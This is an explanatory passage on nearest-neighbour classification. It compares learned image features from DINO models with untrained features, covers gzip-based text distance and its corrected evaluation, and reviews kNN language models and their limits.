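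The encoder had trained only on ImageNet photographs, so extra data can't explain its lead over the patch method, although its images were sharper. DINOv2, a larger successor from 2023, trained on 142 million images. With its features, nearest neighbours scored 83.5% and a trained linear classifier scored 86.5%. With features this good, trained boundaries beat stored examples by about 3 points.

Nearest neighbours have since become a routine test of new encoders. *Growing to See* (2026) stores the features of all 1,281,167 ImageNet training photographs and finds the photographs most similar to a new one. The similarity s between two photographs is the cosine of the angle between their feature lists, and each neighbour votes with a weight proportional to exp(s/0.07). A neighbour with a similarity of 0.8 counts about four times as much as one with 0.7.

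Small differences between published scores mean little because researchers choose the number of neighbours in different ways. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) always uses 10 neighbours. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) tries five values between 5 and 100 and reports the best, while *Growing to See* does the same with four values between 10 and 200. Choosing the best value on the test photographs also makes the scores slightly too high.

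*DINOv3* (2025) uses a linear classifier for its main classification tests, reaching 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 88.4% on ImageNet. For some other tasks, it trains nothing on top of the encoder. In one, someone outlines the objects in the first frame of a video, and the program copies the labels to later frames by finding patches with similar features.

The data-derived step can stay fixed while only the features change. On one set of videos, the tracking score was 83.3 out of 100 with DINOv3's features, 76.6 with DINOv2's, and 49.8 with PEcore's. PEcore, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, is nevertheless slightly better than DINOv3 at classifying ImageNet photographs. Features useful for identifying what is in a picture don't necessarily encode where each part is, and searching for neighbours can't recover information that the features leave out.

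### Where the accuracy comes from

The table orders the image results roughly by how much each method learns before the final classifier. A dash means there is no comparable figure here.

| How the features arise | Final classifier | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | nearest neighbour | 38.6 | – |
| Fixed convolutional structure | kernel machine | 77.7 | – |
| Fixed convolutional structure, whitening, altered copies | kernel machine | 91.2 | – |
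| Patches sampled from the data | linear | 86.9 | 36.0 |
| Layers of forests | boosted trees | 69.0 | – |
| DINO, trained on ImageNet without labels | nearest neighbour | – | 78.3 |
| DINOv2, trained on 142 million images | nearest neighbour | – | 83.5 |
| DINOv3, trained on 1.7 billion images | linear | 99.6 | 88.4 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement over raw pixels comes from structure that people designed. A convolutional kernel is twice as accurate as a method that compares images by pixel distance, even though it learns no features. Part of that gain comes from the kernel machine itself, since a plain Gaussian kernel reaches 57.4% accuracy. Training the features adds a few more percentage points.

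On ImageNet, the best method with untrained features classifies little more than a third of the photographs correctly, while nearest neighbours in learned features classifies more than three-quarters correctly. Learned features are therefore more important than the CIFAR-10 results alone would suggest. On both datasets, accuracy depends far more on how a method represents the images than on whether it stores them.

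### Comparing texts by compressing them

Text has an equivalent of raw pixel distance that also requires no training. A compression program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones. If two texts share many words, compressing them together therefore saves more space than it would for unrelated texts. With C for compressed length and xy for the two texts joined together, a standard measure of distance is

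(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Suppose two articles compress to 100 and 120 bytes. If they compress to 150 bytes together, the distance is (150 − 100)/120 = 0.42. If they have little in common and compress to 210 bytes together, the distance is (210 − 100)/120 = 0.92.

*Low-Resource Fast Text Classification Based on Intra-Class and Inter-Class Distance Calculation* (2024) traces the idea to a 2002 paper by Benedetto and colleagues. It became widely known through *Less is More* (2022), in which Zhiying Jiang and her co-authors combined gzip with nearest neighbours. They reported that this method was about as accurate as neural networks on familiar kinds of text, and more accurate than pretrained language models on unfamiliar kinds.

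Some of those scores were too high because the program counted a prediction as correct if either of the two nearest neighbours had the right label, as the programmer Ken Schutte noticed in July 2023. Suppose both neighbours have the right label for 60% of texts and exactly one does for another 20%. This scoring gives 80%, but choosing between the two labels at random would give 70% on average.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, corrected the scores and found that the method did less well mainly where there was plenty of training data. He also replaced gzip with a distance based on which words the texts contain, regardless of order, which was faster and worked as well or better. Much of what gzip measures is probably shared vocabulary, so two articles that describe the same event in different words can look unrelated.

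### Nearest-neighbour language models

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added stored examples to a trained language model, which predicts the next word of a text. They ran the model over a large collection of text and, at every position, saved the model's internal vector for the preceding words paired with the word that came next. For WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this datastore has about 103 million pairs.

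To predict a new word, the program finds the entries whose vectors are closest to the current one. Each entry votes for its own next word, and closer entries count more. The final probability mixes this vote with the model's own prediction:

p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM.

When λ is 0.25 and the model gives the correct word a probability of 2%, the mixture gives it 21.5% if the neighbours give it 80%, and 1.5% if none of the neighbours has it.

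The datastore reduced the model's perplexity on WikiText-103 by 2.9 points, to 15.79, without further training. Perplexity is 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct word, so this probability rose from about 5.3% to 6.3%. The datastore helped most with rare patterns such as facts. Because the data is separate from the weights, Khandelwal and colleagues could also adapt the model to a new subject by replacing the datastore.

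They concluded that learning which passages are similar is easier than predicting the next word. But their similarity measure uses vectors from a network already trained to predict the next word. The experiment therefore shows that stored examples can improve a trained model, but it doesn't show that they can replace one.

Later studies found that the lower perplexity didn't lead to better writing. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Shufan Wang and co-authors, 2023) found that the datastore made predictions worse for most words but much better for a minority. This can still reduce perplexity, because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability. In the example above, going from 2% to 21.5% makes up for about eight cases in which the neighbours are no help. But a generated text contains all those slightly worse choices. The neighbours also became less reliable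 as the model searched with text it had written itself.

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found that nearest-neighbour language models do well on tasks that mostly require recall but struggle to combine several pieces of information, even with perfect retrieval.

In 2025, Cao and colleagues went back to storing the knowledge in weights. Their Memory Decoder is a small transformer trained to imitate a datastore's predictions. It can be combined with a language model in place of the datastore, which removes the need to keep or search the stored text.
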